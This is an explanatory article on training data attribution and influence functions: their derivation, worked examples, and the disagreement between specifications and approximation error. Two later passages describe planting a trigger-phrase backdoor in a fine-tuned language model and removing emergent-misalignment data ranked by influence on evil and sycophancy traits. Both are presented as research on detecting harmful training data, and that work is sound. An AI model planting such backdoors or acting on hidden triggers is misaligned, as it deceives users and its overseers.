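# Training data influence: the lack of an agreed definition and of principled approximations

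## What data influence means and where the standard formula comes from

Data influence is the effect that particular training examples have on what a trained model does. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model fits a large set of examples. One can then ask which of those examples made the model produce a given output, and how the model would behave without them. Training data attribution is the task of answering these questions with numbers, usually one score for each training example.

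Much interpretability research takes the trained model as fixed and explains an output by looking inside the model or at the input. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) wanted to explain where the model itself came from. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four were returners, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. They found the cause by computing influence scores for one misclassified child, which showed that each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The cause was not apparent from the model's coefficients,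 since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. Researchers hope for broader uses with large language models, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists tracing a stated fact to its source and diagnosing hallucinations among them.

Influence scores are hard to rely on partly because researchers have no agreed definition of the quantity they are scoring. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, found that the definitions in use were in places "orthogonal" to each other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, observe that different methods often rank the same examples incompatibly for the same model and dataset. They think much of this disagreement arises because the methods estimate different quantities, although people usually attribute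 it to approximation error. If so, better approximation would not make those methods agree.

The other gap is that few computationally practical methods have a known error. Even for trajectory-based attribution, which follows an example's effect through the training run, practitioners cannot tell how large the error is in a given run or what causes it, according to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026).

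### Notation and the leave-one-out effect

Let $\mathcal{D} = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$ be the training set, where each $z_k$ is one example: an image with its label, say, or a passage of text. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's $p$ parameters. The per-example loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$, so lower is better. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible,

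$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta),$$

and $\hat\theta$ denotes the trained parameters. The query $q$ is the test input or output whose behaviour one wants to trace back to the data. The behaviour $B(q;\theta)$ is a single number computed from the model at that query. It might be the loss on $q$, or the score that the model gives to one particular answer.

The gradient of a function, written $\nabla$, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the function rises or falls as that parameter changes slightly. At a minimum, every slope is zero. The Hessian is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as each parameter changes. With a single parameter, it is one number, the curvature, which is large at a narrow minimum and small at a flat one. Below, $H$ always means the Hessian of the training loss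 $R$ at $\hat\theta$.

The most direct definition of influence is the leave-one-out effect. Remove $z_k$ from the training set, retrain, call the new parameters $\hat\theta_{-k}$, and take the difference in behaviour:

$$B(q;\hat\theta_{-k}) - B(q;\hat\theta).$$

If $B$ is the loss on the query, a positive leave-one-out effect means that the model does worse on the query without $z_k$, so $z_k$ was helping.

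This difference is an estimand, the exact quantity we want to know. Computing it for every example takes $n$ retrainings, which is impractical for a large model. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in multilayer networks, determining even one example's exact effect can be NP-complete in the worst case, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in reasonable time as the problem grows. Practitioners therefore use estimators, procedures that approximate an estimand. An estimator's error is meaningful only once someone has chosen the estimand, and a good deal of the confusion in this field comes from people using scores without specifying one.

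### Deriving the influence function

The influence function replaces removal with something much gentler. Instead of deleting an example, change its weight in the training loss by a small amount $\epsilon$ and ask how fast the trained parameters move. The reweighted training problem is to minimise

$$R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta),$$

and its solution $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ depends on $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average, so the solution is the leave-one-out model. The two models one wants to compare are thus the ends of a continuous path, and the plan is to find the path's initial direction and extend it in a straight line.

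Since $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is a minimum, the gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_k;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This optimality condition holds all along the path, so one can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$. The parameters themselves depend on $\epsilon$, which is how second derivatives come in:

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell(z_k;\hat\theta_\epsilon)\right]\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z_k;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

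Now set $\epsilon = 0$. The second term in the bracket vanishes, the first becomes $H$, and solving for the derivative gives

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

That is the influence of $z_k$ on the parameters. To get from parameters to the query, apply the chain rule, which multiplies the movement of the parameters by the sensitivity of the behaviour to them:

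$$\left.\frac{dB(q;\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla B(q;\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_k;\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying by $-1/n$ turns this rate into an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, $\frac{1}{n}\nabla B^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell$. The change of sign can confuse people. When the behaviour is a test loss, a positive rate means that more weight on the example raises the loss, so the example harms that prediction (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

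The example's gradient represents its pull on the parameters, and at the minimum the pulls of all the examples cancel. The inverse Hessian converts a pull into a movement. The same pull moves the parameters further in a direction where the loss is flat, because moving that way raises the total loss on the other examples only slightly. The query gradient then picks out the part of this movement that affects $B$.

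Koh and Liang deleted the middle factor, $H^{-1}$, to test whether it was needed. In a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, the formula without it scored every training image with the query's label as helpful and every other image as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the query. The shortcut failed because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative inner product, and the sign of the score depends only on the labels.

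The derivation uses four assumptions, and it is worth seeing where each one enters.

- The training loss has a unique minimum. Otherwise "the model one gets without $z_k$" does not name a single thing, and the path may not exist.
- Training has converged to that minimum. The first equation sets the gradient to zero, and a run that stops early leaves some gradient over.
- The loss is smooth: it has second derivatives in the parameters. The behaviour needs a first derivative too.
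- The Hessian is invertible, and at a minimum this means positive definite, with the loss curving upward in every direction.

These assumptions are usually summarized as "strictly convex", but strict convexity does not guarantee the last one. For example, $\theta^4$ is strictly convex and has a unique minimum at zero, but its second derivative there is zero, and the formula divides by the second derivative. Under all four assumptions, the implicit function theorem guarantees that $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ exists near $\epsilon = 0$ and varies smoothly with $\epsilon$, and Deng and colleagues use this theorem to derive the formula. Neural networks generally violate several of these assumptions.

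Even when all four conditions hold, they ensure only that the derivative is correct. Using it to estimate the effect of removing an example means extrapolating from an infinitesimal change in the example's weight to a change of $1/n$, and nothing above shows how accurate that extrapolation is.

### The mean of four numbers

A small example shows the size of that extrapolation. The training set is 1, 2, 3, 10, and the model has one parameter, $\theta$, with squared-distance loss $\ell(z;\theta) = (z-\theta)^2$. The mean minimises the average loss, so $\hat\theta = 4$. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the exact change in $\hat\theta$ is $-2$.

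The influence function uses the gradient of the loss at $z = 10$, which is $-2(10-4) = -12$, and the Hessian, which is 2. The derivative is therefore $-\frac{1}{2}\times(-12) = 6$, and multiplying it by $-\frac{1}{4}$ gives a predicted change of $-1.5$. The prediction has the right sign, but its magnitude is a quarter too small.

All four assumptions hold perfectly here, so the shortfall must come from the extrapolation. One can write the path down exactly. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10, the weighted mean is $(4 + 10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, which differs from 4 by

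$$\frac{6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

The influence function keeps the $6\epsilon$ and drops the denominator. At $\epsilon = -\frac{1}{4}$ it gives $-1.5$, while the full expression divides this by $\frac{3}{4}$ and gives $-2$. The difference comes from the curvature term $\epsilon\nabla^2\ell$, which vanished from the derivation at $\epsilon = 0$. Removing an example removes both its gradient and its curvature, which limits how far the parameters move, but the formula includes only the effect of removing the gradient.

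| Removed value | New mean | Exact change | Influence function's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

Every prediction is too small by the same factor, $(n-1)/n$, so the ranking of the examples is exactly right, and with a thousand numbers the shortfall would be a tenth of a percent. The correct ranking and the small shortfall are partly due to using the mean. In linear regression, the shortfall depends on the example's leverage, which is roughly how unusual its inputs are. Leverage varies between examples, so the ranking can change as well.

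Adding a query brings in a second error. Suppose the behaviour is the squared loss on a test value of 5. With all the data this loss is $(5-4)^2 = 1$, and without the 10 it is $(5-2)^2 = 9$, so the leave-one-out effect is $+8$. The chain rule estimates this effect as the query gradient, $-2$, times the predicted movement, $-1.5$, which is $+3$. Using the exact movement of $-2$ would only raise the estimate to $+4$. It would still miss the other 4 units because the squared loss curves upward as the parameter moves, while the formula follows its tangent. The estimate of $+3$ has the right sign (the 10 was helping with this query), but it is less than half the true effect.

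Whether this counts as an error depends on the quantity being estimated. The influence function gives $-1.5$ for the leave-one-out effect on the mean, which is actually $-2$. But it gives the exact value, 6, for the rate at which the mean responds to a tiny change in weight. Papers use the same formula for both quantities.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

The formula predates its use in machine learning and grew out of concern about bad data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the values in a dataset are usually wrong. He wanted to know which statistical procedures let a single bad value change the result substantially. One of his examples was a well-known set of ten measurements comparing how much two drugs prolonged sleep. Their mean is 1.58 and their median is 1.30. Removing the largest value, 4.6, lowers the mean to 1.24, a fall of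 0.34. The influence function predicts a fall of 0.30.

His tool was the influence curve, which he had introduced in 1968. Take a distribution $F$ and a procedure $T$ that turns distributions into estimates. Mix in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of probability concentrated at a point $x$ (written $\delta_x$), and look at the rate of change:

$$\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\{(1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\,\delta_x\} - T(F)}{\epsilon}.$$

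The influence curve at $x$ is roughly the change in an estimate that one more observation at $x$ would cause. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974), which machine-learning papers usually cite, treats it as the first derivative of an estimator. For the mean, the curve is $x$ minus the mean, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away, so one extreme observation can shift the mean by any amount. A robust estimator has a bounded curve. Hampel used the curve to judge and design estimators, while attribution research uses the same derivative to judge data.

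For the 10 in the worked example, Hampel's curve gives $10 - 4 = 6$, the same derivative as before. But his path is slightly different, because his mixture takes weight away from the other points as it adds weight to $x$. Along this path the 10 disappears at $\epsilon = -\frac{1}{3}$ instead of $-\frac{1}{4}$, and $6 \times (-\frac{1}{3})$ is $-2$, the exact answer. The two versions therefore have the same derivative but give different predictions for removal. Hampel described his method as considering "infinitesimal changes and extrapolating them back to finite samples", and this extrapolation can be done in more than one way.

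From the 1970s, R. Dennis Cook and other statisticians studied how deleting a data point changes a fitted regression. Their datasets were tiny by later standards, and one 1980 example fitted 10 parameters to 24 points. Some of them tried to base these deletion diagnostics on the influence curve. Cook (1986) noted that the curve relies on a suitable function of the true underlying distribution, and thought that, although it had been useful for designing robust estimators, it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics. Statisticians therefore had no consensus about the right formal object, even for linear regression.

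Koh and Liang brought the formula into modern machine learning in 2017. Much of their contribution was computational. Forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, which is infeasible with millions of parameters, so they computed the product of $H^{-1}$ with the query gradient iteratively, without forming the Hessian. The same product can be reused for every training example, so each score then requires only one more gradient and a dot product.

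They also compared the predictions with actual retraining on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The first model was logistic regression, a simple classifier that satisfies the assumptions, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model had misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss, and retrained the model without each one in turn. Predicted and actual changes matched closely, and they report that the pattern held more broadly. This is good evidence that the extrapolation is harmless for a convex model with a lot of data, as the $(n-1)/n$ factor suggests. Because they tested only the images with the largest predicted influence, the comparison could not have revealed a highly influential image that the formula had scored near zero.

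Koh and Liang also tested the smoothness assumption on a support vector machine, whose loss has a kink. The formula considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples. The second derivative of the loss is zero on either side of the kink, so it does not show how near an example is to the kink. When they computed influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, keeping the same trained weights, the correlation with retraining on the original loss was 0.95.

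Koh and Liang's neural network was a small convolutional one with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite. To make the Hessian invertible, they added damping, a positive multiple of the identity matrix (here 0.01). For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This result did much to persuade people that the formula works even when its assumptions don't hold, though Deng and colleagues point out that the networks in these experiments were small. Koh and Liang also measured the actual changes differently for the network. After removing an image, they continued training from the already trained weights for another 30,000 steps rather than retraining from scratch. The starting point can affect the result in a neural network, unlike in a convex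 problem, where every run ends at the same minimum, so the 0.86 measures agreement with one particular kind of retraining.

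## The three choices that fix an influence question

Continuing to train a network without one example and retraining it from scratch without that example can give different leave-one-out effects, and neither answer is wrong. In Li and colleagues' general framework for such cases, an influence score has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the behaviour $B$ to explain, the intervention $\mathcal{P}$ on the training data, and the counterfactual training process $\mathcal{T}$, which turns the altered data into an altered model. They call these choices a specification, $\mathcal{S} = (B, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T})$.

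Suppose a student reads twenty books over a year and then sits an exam, and we want to know how much one of the books mattered.

- The behaviour could be her total mark, whether she passed, or how confident she was about question 7. A book can raise her confidence without changing her mark.
- The intervention could be that she never read the book, or that she read it twice.
- The training process could be to repeat the whole year with that one change, or to take the student as she is now and give her one more evening with the book. Over a whole year, another book might have taught her the same things, so the books that matter most to the year need not be the ones that would help most tonight.

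Formally, the influence of example $z_k$ on query $q$ is

$$I(z_k, q;\,\mathcal{S}) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta'_k) - B(q;\hat\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta'_k$ are the parameters that $\mathcal{T}$ produces after the intervention on $z_k$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. A positive value means that the intervention raises $B$. The leave-one-out effect is the case where $\mathcal{P}$ removes the example and $\mathcal{T}$ retrains the model.

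Parts of this framework appeared in earlier work. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) credits earlier papers, including *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), with separating the target from its approximation. Deng and colleagues had already divided attribution into the behaviour, the training entity (a token, an example or a domain) and the influence measure. Li and colleagues split the influence measure into an intervention and a training process, and argue that earlier work mostly ignored the choice of behaviour.

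### Mismatch and approximation error

Specification mismatch occurs when two methods estimate different quantities. Approximation error is the distance between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to estimate. For the mean of four numbers, the influence function gave the exact rate of change, so it had approximation error only when used to estimate the effect of removing a number. A better algorithm can reduce approximation error but not specification mismatch.

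Li and colleagues fill in the three choices for the common families of estimators as follows.

| Estimator | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Model's output on the query | Add a loss that rewards a higher output on $z_k$ | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Upweight $z_k$ | One gradient step |
| Trajectory-based methods | Query loss | Upweight $z_k$ | Effects accumulated over the training run |
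| Influence functions | Query loss | Upweight $z_k$ infinitesimally | Re-optimise near the current model |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour on the query | Remove $z_k$ | Retrain |

A feature-similarity score is the inner product $\langle\phi(q),\phi(x_k)\rangle$ of two feature vectors, where $x_k$ is the input part of $z_k$. Computing it involves no training, so for the feature-similarity row Li and colleagues reconstruct a question that the score answers. They put a linear layer on top of frozen features and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ that raises the output on $x_k$. This step changes the output on $q$ by exactly $\eta\langle\phi(q),\phi(x_k)\rangle$.

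### Changing one choice at a time

Showing that mismatch alone can change a ranking requires exact values for both quantities. For most of their comparisons, Li and colleagues got these values by training a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, which contains small images of clothing. They added a small penalty on large parameters, which makes the training loss strongly convex, so it has a single minimum. They could find this minimum almost exactly for both the original and the altered data. Each run used 20,000 training images, and they ranked 1,000 candidate images for each of 1,000 queries. They then repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, where the loss is not convex.

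They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Comparison | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
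| Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One gradient step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The last row shows the largest disagreement. A single step follows the example's gradient unchanged, while the inverse Hessian stretches the movement along directions where the loss is flat. On FashionMNIST, this difference made the two rankings almost unrelated. They still shared 38% of the examples in their top twentieth, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so the rankings agree more at the top than $\tau$ suggests. Li and colleagues added damping of 0.01, so the inverse Hessian was not quite exact, but this probably didn't cause the disagreement, because heavy damping makes the inverse Hessian behave more like a single step.

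The results for interventions are less impressive than they look, because some of the weights are large. If the training loss is an average over 20,000 images, adding a weight of 0.001 to one image is equivalent to adding 20 copies of it, and adding 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2,000. At a weight of 0.00001, equivalent to a fifth of a copy, the agreement with removal was 0.980. So for this model, removing an image and reweighting it slightly give nearly the same ranking.

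On CIFAR-10, the same comparison gave values near zero, but I'd be wary of reading that as pure mismatch.

The effects of removal and upweighting had the same sign for only 5% and 11% of the candidates, whereas unrelated effects would match about half the time. This comparison flips the sign for removal, since removing an image is the opposite of upweighting it. Unfinished training would explain the low agreement. If the network had not reached a minimum, re-optimising it could improve its performance on the query whichever image was changed. Removal and upweighting would then shift the behaviour in the same direction and have opposite signs after the flip.

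Li and colleagues also held the specification fixed and varied the size of the change, which isolates approximation error. When the behaviour was query loss or hard margin, the first-order estimate of a one-step update ranked images less accurately as the step grew. It stayed accurate for the logit, which is linear in this model's parameters.

### What counts as the behaviour

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The hard margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The soft margin compares the correct class with all the other classes together, and equals the log-odds of the correct class. The table below shows an invented case with three classes, where the correct class starts with a score of 2 and the others with 1 and 0. It lists the scores after upweighting each of three training examples.

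| Upweighted example | Scores (right class first) | Logit | Hard margin | Probability of right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2.5, 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| B | 2, 0.8, 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.62 |
| C | 1.5, 0.4, −1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.71 |

Example A is the most helpful by logit, B by hard margin, and C by probability. Query loss ranks the examples in the same order as probability. Example A raises the correct answer's logit by one point but lowers its probability, because it raises another answer's logit more.

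Query loss and soft margin agree perfectly because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other. Li and colleagues prove that such a pair always gives the same exact ranking, but their proof assumes that each intervention leads to a single model. When training is random, the definition averages over many models, and averaging can change the order. Suppose upweighting one example gives a soft margin of 0 or 10 with equal chance, and upweighting another always gives 4. The first has a better average margin (5 against 4) but a worse average loss (0.35 against 0.02).

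In principle, researchers leave the behaviour open. *MAGIC* (2025) allows any function that turns a trained model into a number, and *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) is deliberately neutral between loss, prediction and other quantities. In practice, the change in test loss is the usual example and ground truth. Researchers who use another quantity have often chosen it for convenience, but a quantity that is easy to predict may not be the one the user wants explained. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a widely used scalable method, uses the log-odds for classification because a linear function of the training data predicts them well. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the same measure for most classification tasks but uses the training loss for the language model GPT-2.

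*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining in a synthetic test where the query objective differed from the training loss. Estimates that defaulted to the training loss instead of using the query objective were often wrong by orders of magnitude.

Li and colleagues tested the choice on the practical task of finding mislabelled images. They trained an image classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabelled, and ranked the images by how much each seemed to harm predictions on 5,000 images with trusted labels. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the mislabelled images come first and about 0.2 here if the order is random. TracIn, a trajectory-based method that adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints, scored 0.349 with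 loss and 0.602 with the logit. LiSSA, the iterative inverse-Hessian method that Koh and Liang used, scored higher with loss (0.535) than with the logit (0.421), and higher still with the hard margin (0.587). Removing the tenth of the images that TracIn ranked most harmful and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 points when the ranking used the logit and by 1.1 when it used loss.

With a language model, the choice of behaviour can determine which kind of faulty training example an influence method finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions whose responses gave an explanation and then an answer. They put a wrong answer in 500 of the responses and an irrelevant explanation in another 500. For the wrong answers, methods that used the answer's logit or margin scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while those that used the loss on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13, about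 chance. Explanation loss worked better for the irrelevant explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin. Loss averaged over the whole response did worse on the wrong answers than on the irrelevant explanations, probably because the answer is one token among many.

They also planted a backdoor with 500 examples that taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. TracIn found these examples with an AUPRC of 0.872 using the answer logit and 0.481 using response loss. Removing the 500 examples it ranked highest with the answer logit cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%, the same as removing all the planted examples.

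Often the behaviour of interest has no usable gradient. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which sentences teach a language model grammar. They tested the model on minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in a single respect. Accuracy on a pair is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore replaced accuracy with a smooth loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1.

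For one pair, this gives the same exact ranking as $m$. Over many pairs it does not, because the gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$. A pair the model gets right by a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.02, and one it gets wrong by a margin of 1 has a weight of 0.73. The surrogate therefore ranks sentences higher if they would help where the model's grammar is weak. Dai and colleagues checked the surrogate against accuracy, their actual target. They set aside sentences that directly showed the construction in question, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained from scratch. For all 15 grammatical phenomena and all five models, accuracy on unused pairs fell further than it did after deleting a matched random group, by a median of about 12 points.

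### Using an internal concept as the behaviour

A user worried about an "evil" or sycophantic model is asking about a trait, and no single response captures it. Loss on one response also depends on its wording and incidental topics. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the loss with a quantity inside the model. Let $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, and let $v$ be a direction in that space that tracks the trait. The behaviour becomes

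$$B(x;\theta) = \langle v, a_\ell(x;\theta)\rangle,$$

which is how strongly the input activates the concept. The rest of the influence function stays as it was, including the Hessian, for which they use a compact approximation called EK-FAC.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave more widely. Their four datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic, each mixed half and half with benign examples. They ranked the examples by influence on a trait such as evil or sycophancy, removed the most or least influential, retrained, and had another language model score the retrained model for that trait. With Qwen2.5-7B and the evil trait, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets and took almost the same time (1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples against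 1,161). It also beat them for sycophancy, though a method that compares activations along $v$, which needs less compute, did best on two of the datasets.

The gain was less clear on OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations with a small proportion of toxic ones. When Kowal and colleagues kept only a very small share of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions, though within the error bars. It did better when they kept more than 10%. The best result came from the Vector Filter, which takes the inner product of each example's activations with $v$ and ran about 20 times as fast. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8, against 2.3 for the full dataset, with the same instruction-following score. The Vector Filter does not estimate how training would change the model, so here a good description of the trait was more useful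 than such an estimate. However, the filter failed on some of the misalignment data, notably the faulty arithmetic, whose examples looked nothing like the evil behaviour.

### How much of the disagreement is mismatch?

The FashionMNIST results show that mismatch can make rankings disagree even when approximation error is absent or negligible. Li and colleagues go further, claiming that mismatch is a more fundamental source of the disagreement seen in practice, but their experiments do not measure how much of that disagreement it causes. Their practical tasks have no exact reference values, and AUPRC measures how well a method finds planted faults, not how accurately it estimates influence. In the backdoor test, four methods still scored between 0.18 and 0.87 when the behaviour was fixed at the answer logit. These methods differ in both their training processes and their numerical shortcuts,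 so either difference could explain the spread.

The distinction between approximation error and mismatch is informative only when someone fixes the specification independently of the method, based on what the user wants to know. If one may choose the question after seeing the method, approximation error disappears and every disagreement becomes mismatch. Li and colleagues, for example, constructed a question for which feature similarity is exactly right, and the same construction works for any score that is an inner product of features. The framework does not settle which specification to use.

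The best evidence for mismatch in large models may come from Kowal and colleagues, although they were not testing the framework. Concept Influence and their ordinary influence functions use the same intervention, training process and Hessian approximation, but different behaviours. On three of the four misalignment datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.37 to 0.45.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods across five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Methods that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and word overlap, agreed little with each other, while methods of the same kind agreed moderately. The pattern was stable across models, so random numerical noise is an unlikely explanation. Approximation error remains possible, since an approximation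 can distort scores in the same way on every model. To separate approximation error from differences in what the methods are meant to measure, one would have to compute each method's exact target on the same model, then compare the distances between targets with each method's distance from its own target.

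## Influence as the effect of removing an example or a group

Removing data and retraining is the closest this field comes to an ordinary experiment. It involves no derivative, so the loss doesn't have to be smooth and convex, and the behaviour being measured doesn't need a gradient. One can also remove a group of examples, such as all of one person's photographs or everything by one author.

Removal also has a clear causal reading. Courts ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and measuring the leave-one-out effect means asking the same kind of question about a training example. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) apply this test to image generators, citing David Lewis's 1973 paper on causation. They define an output as attributable to a unit of training data if, all else equal, omitting that unit would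 have led to a different output.

### Identical copies

Suppose a training set contains $k$ identical copies of a document that gives some fact, and the trained model will state the fact if it has seen at least one copy. Let $B$ be 1 if the model states the fact and 0 if it doesn't. With $m$ copies in the data,

$$B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0.\end{cases}$$

If $k$ is at least 2, removing one copy leaves at least one other, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing all $k$ copies changes $B$ from 1 to 0, an effect of size 1. The individual effects therefore sum to 0, even though the copies are the only reason the model states the fact.

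These effects are exact, so a better estimator would return the same zeros. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. If two people each throw a lit match into a dry barn, the barn would still have burned if only one of them had done so, so neither person counts as a cause of the fire under the but-for test.

Real models rarely switch between 0 and 1 like this, but even linear regression can come close. Suppose a rare word occurs only in five identical examples, which have the label 1 and contain no other feature. With a small penalty on large weights, training picks the word's weight $w$ to minimise

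$$5(1-w)^2 + 0.01\,w^2,$$

which gives $w = 5/5.01 \approx 0.9980$. With four copies the weight is $4/4.01 \approx 0.9975$, and with none it is 0. Deleting one copy therefore changes the weight by about 0.0005, while deleting all five changes it by 0.998, about 2,000 times as much.

One remedy is to treat all the copies as one unit. Another is to share the credit among them by averaging over many training subsets, which the next section covers. Grouping copies is easy when they are identical, but a large dataset can repeat the same information in different words or pictures, and then it is unclear which examples belong together.

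### Attribution decay in image generators

Dai and Gifford wanted to measure how much removing one training example or group changes the output of a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing predicted noise step by step. They designed a model from which they could delete any example or group exactly, without retraining each time.

This model, a diffusion ensemble, consists of separately trained diffusion models that each see only part of the data. The ensemble averages their predictions at every step. To delete a unit, Dai and Gifford switch off all the components that saw it, which they call ablation. They assign the data so that no other unit disappears at the same time. Each unit gets its own string of 0s and 1s, and a 1 in position $i$ means that component $i$ trains on that unit. Every string has the same number of 1s. With four components and two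 1s per string, there are six possible strings:

$$1100,\quad 1010,\quad 1001,\quad 0110,\quad 0101,\quad 0011.$$

Deleting the unit with the string 1100 switches off the first two components. Every other string has a 1 in the third or fourth position, so each of the other units was used to train at least one remaining component. The number of possible strings grows very quickly with the number of components, and 20 components are enough for 184,756 units.

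For a generated image $y$, let $y'_i$ be the image that the model makes after the deletion of unit $i$, with the same prompt and random noise. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any single deletion causes,

$$\mathrm{CR}(y) = \max_i\, d(y, y'_i),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two images. If the radius is small, no single unit made much difference to the image.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on images from seven public collections, with between 256 and 162,770 images per ensemble. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, and they call this attribution decay. The law fitted fairly well when they compared images pixel by pixel ($R^2 = 0.85$) and less well when they compared what the images depicted ($R^2 = 0.59$). In six of the ensembles, a unit was all the images of one person, and in two it was all the works of one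 artist. The radius was also smaller with more data in these cases, although for artists there were only two ensembles to compare, trained on 1,336 and 50,000 artworks.

Deletion can also show that a training image had little influence on an output it resembles. For one image from the ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest training image by pixel comparison was an eighteenth-century landscape by Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford deleted all of Jones's works, the generated image barely changed. Such false attributions were more common in ensembles with larger training sets.

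A radius of exactly zero is very unlikely when pixels can take any value, because a deletion nearly always changes at least one pixel slightly. To look for exact zeros, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on handwritten digits whose pixels were only black or white. Of 3,731 digits it generated, 14 stayed identical under every deletion.

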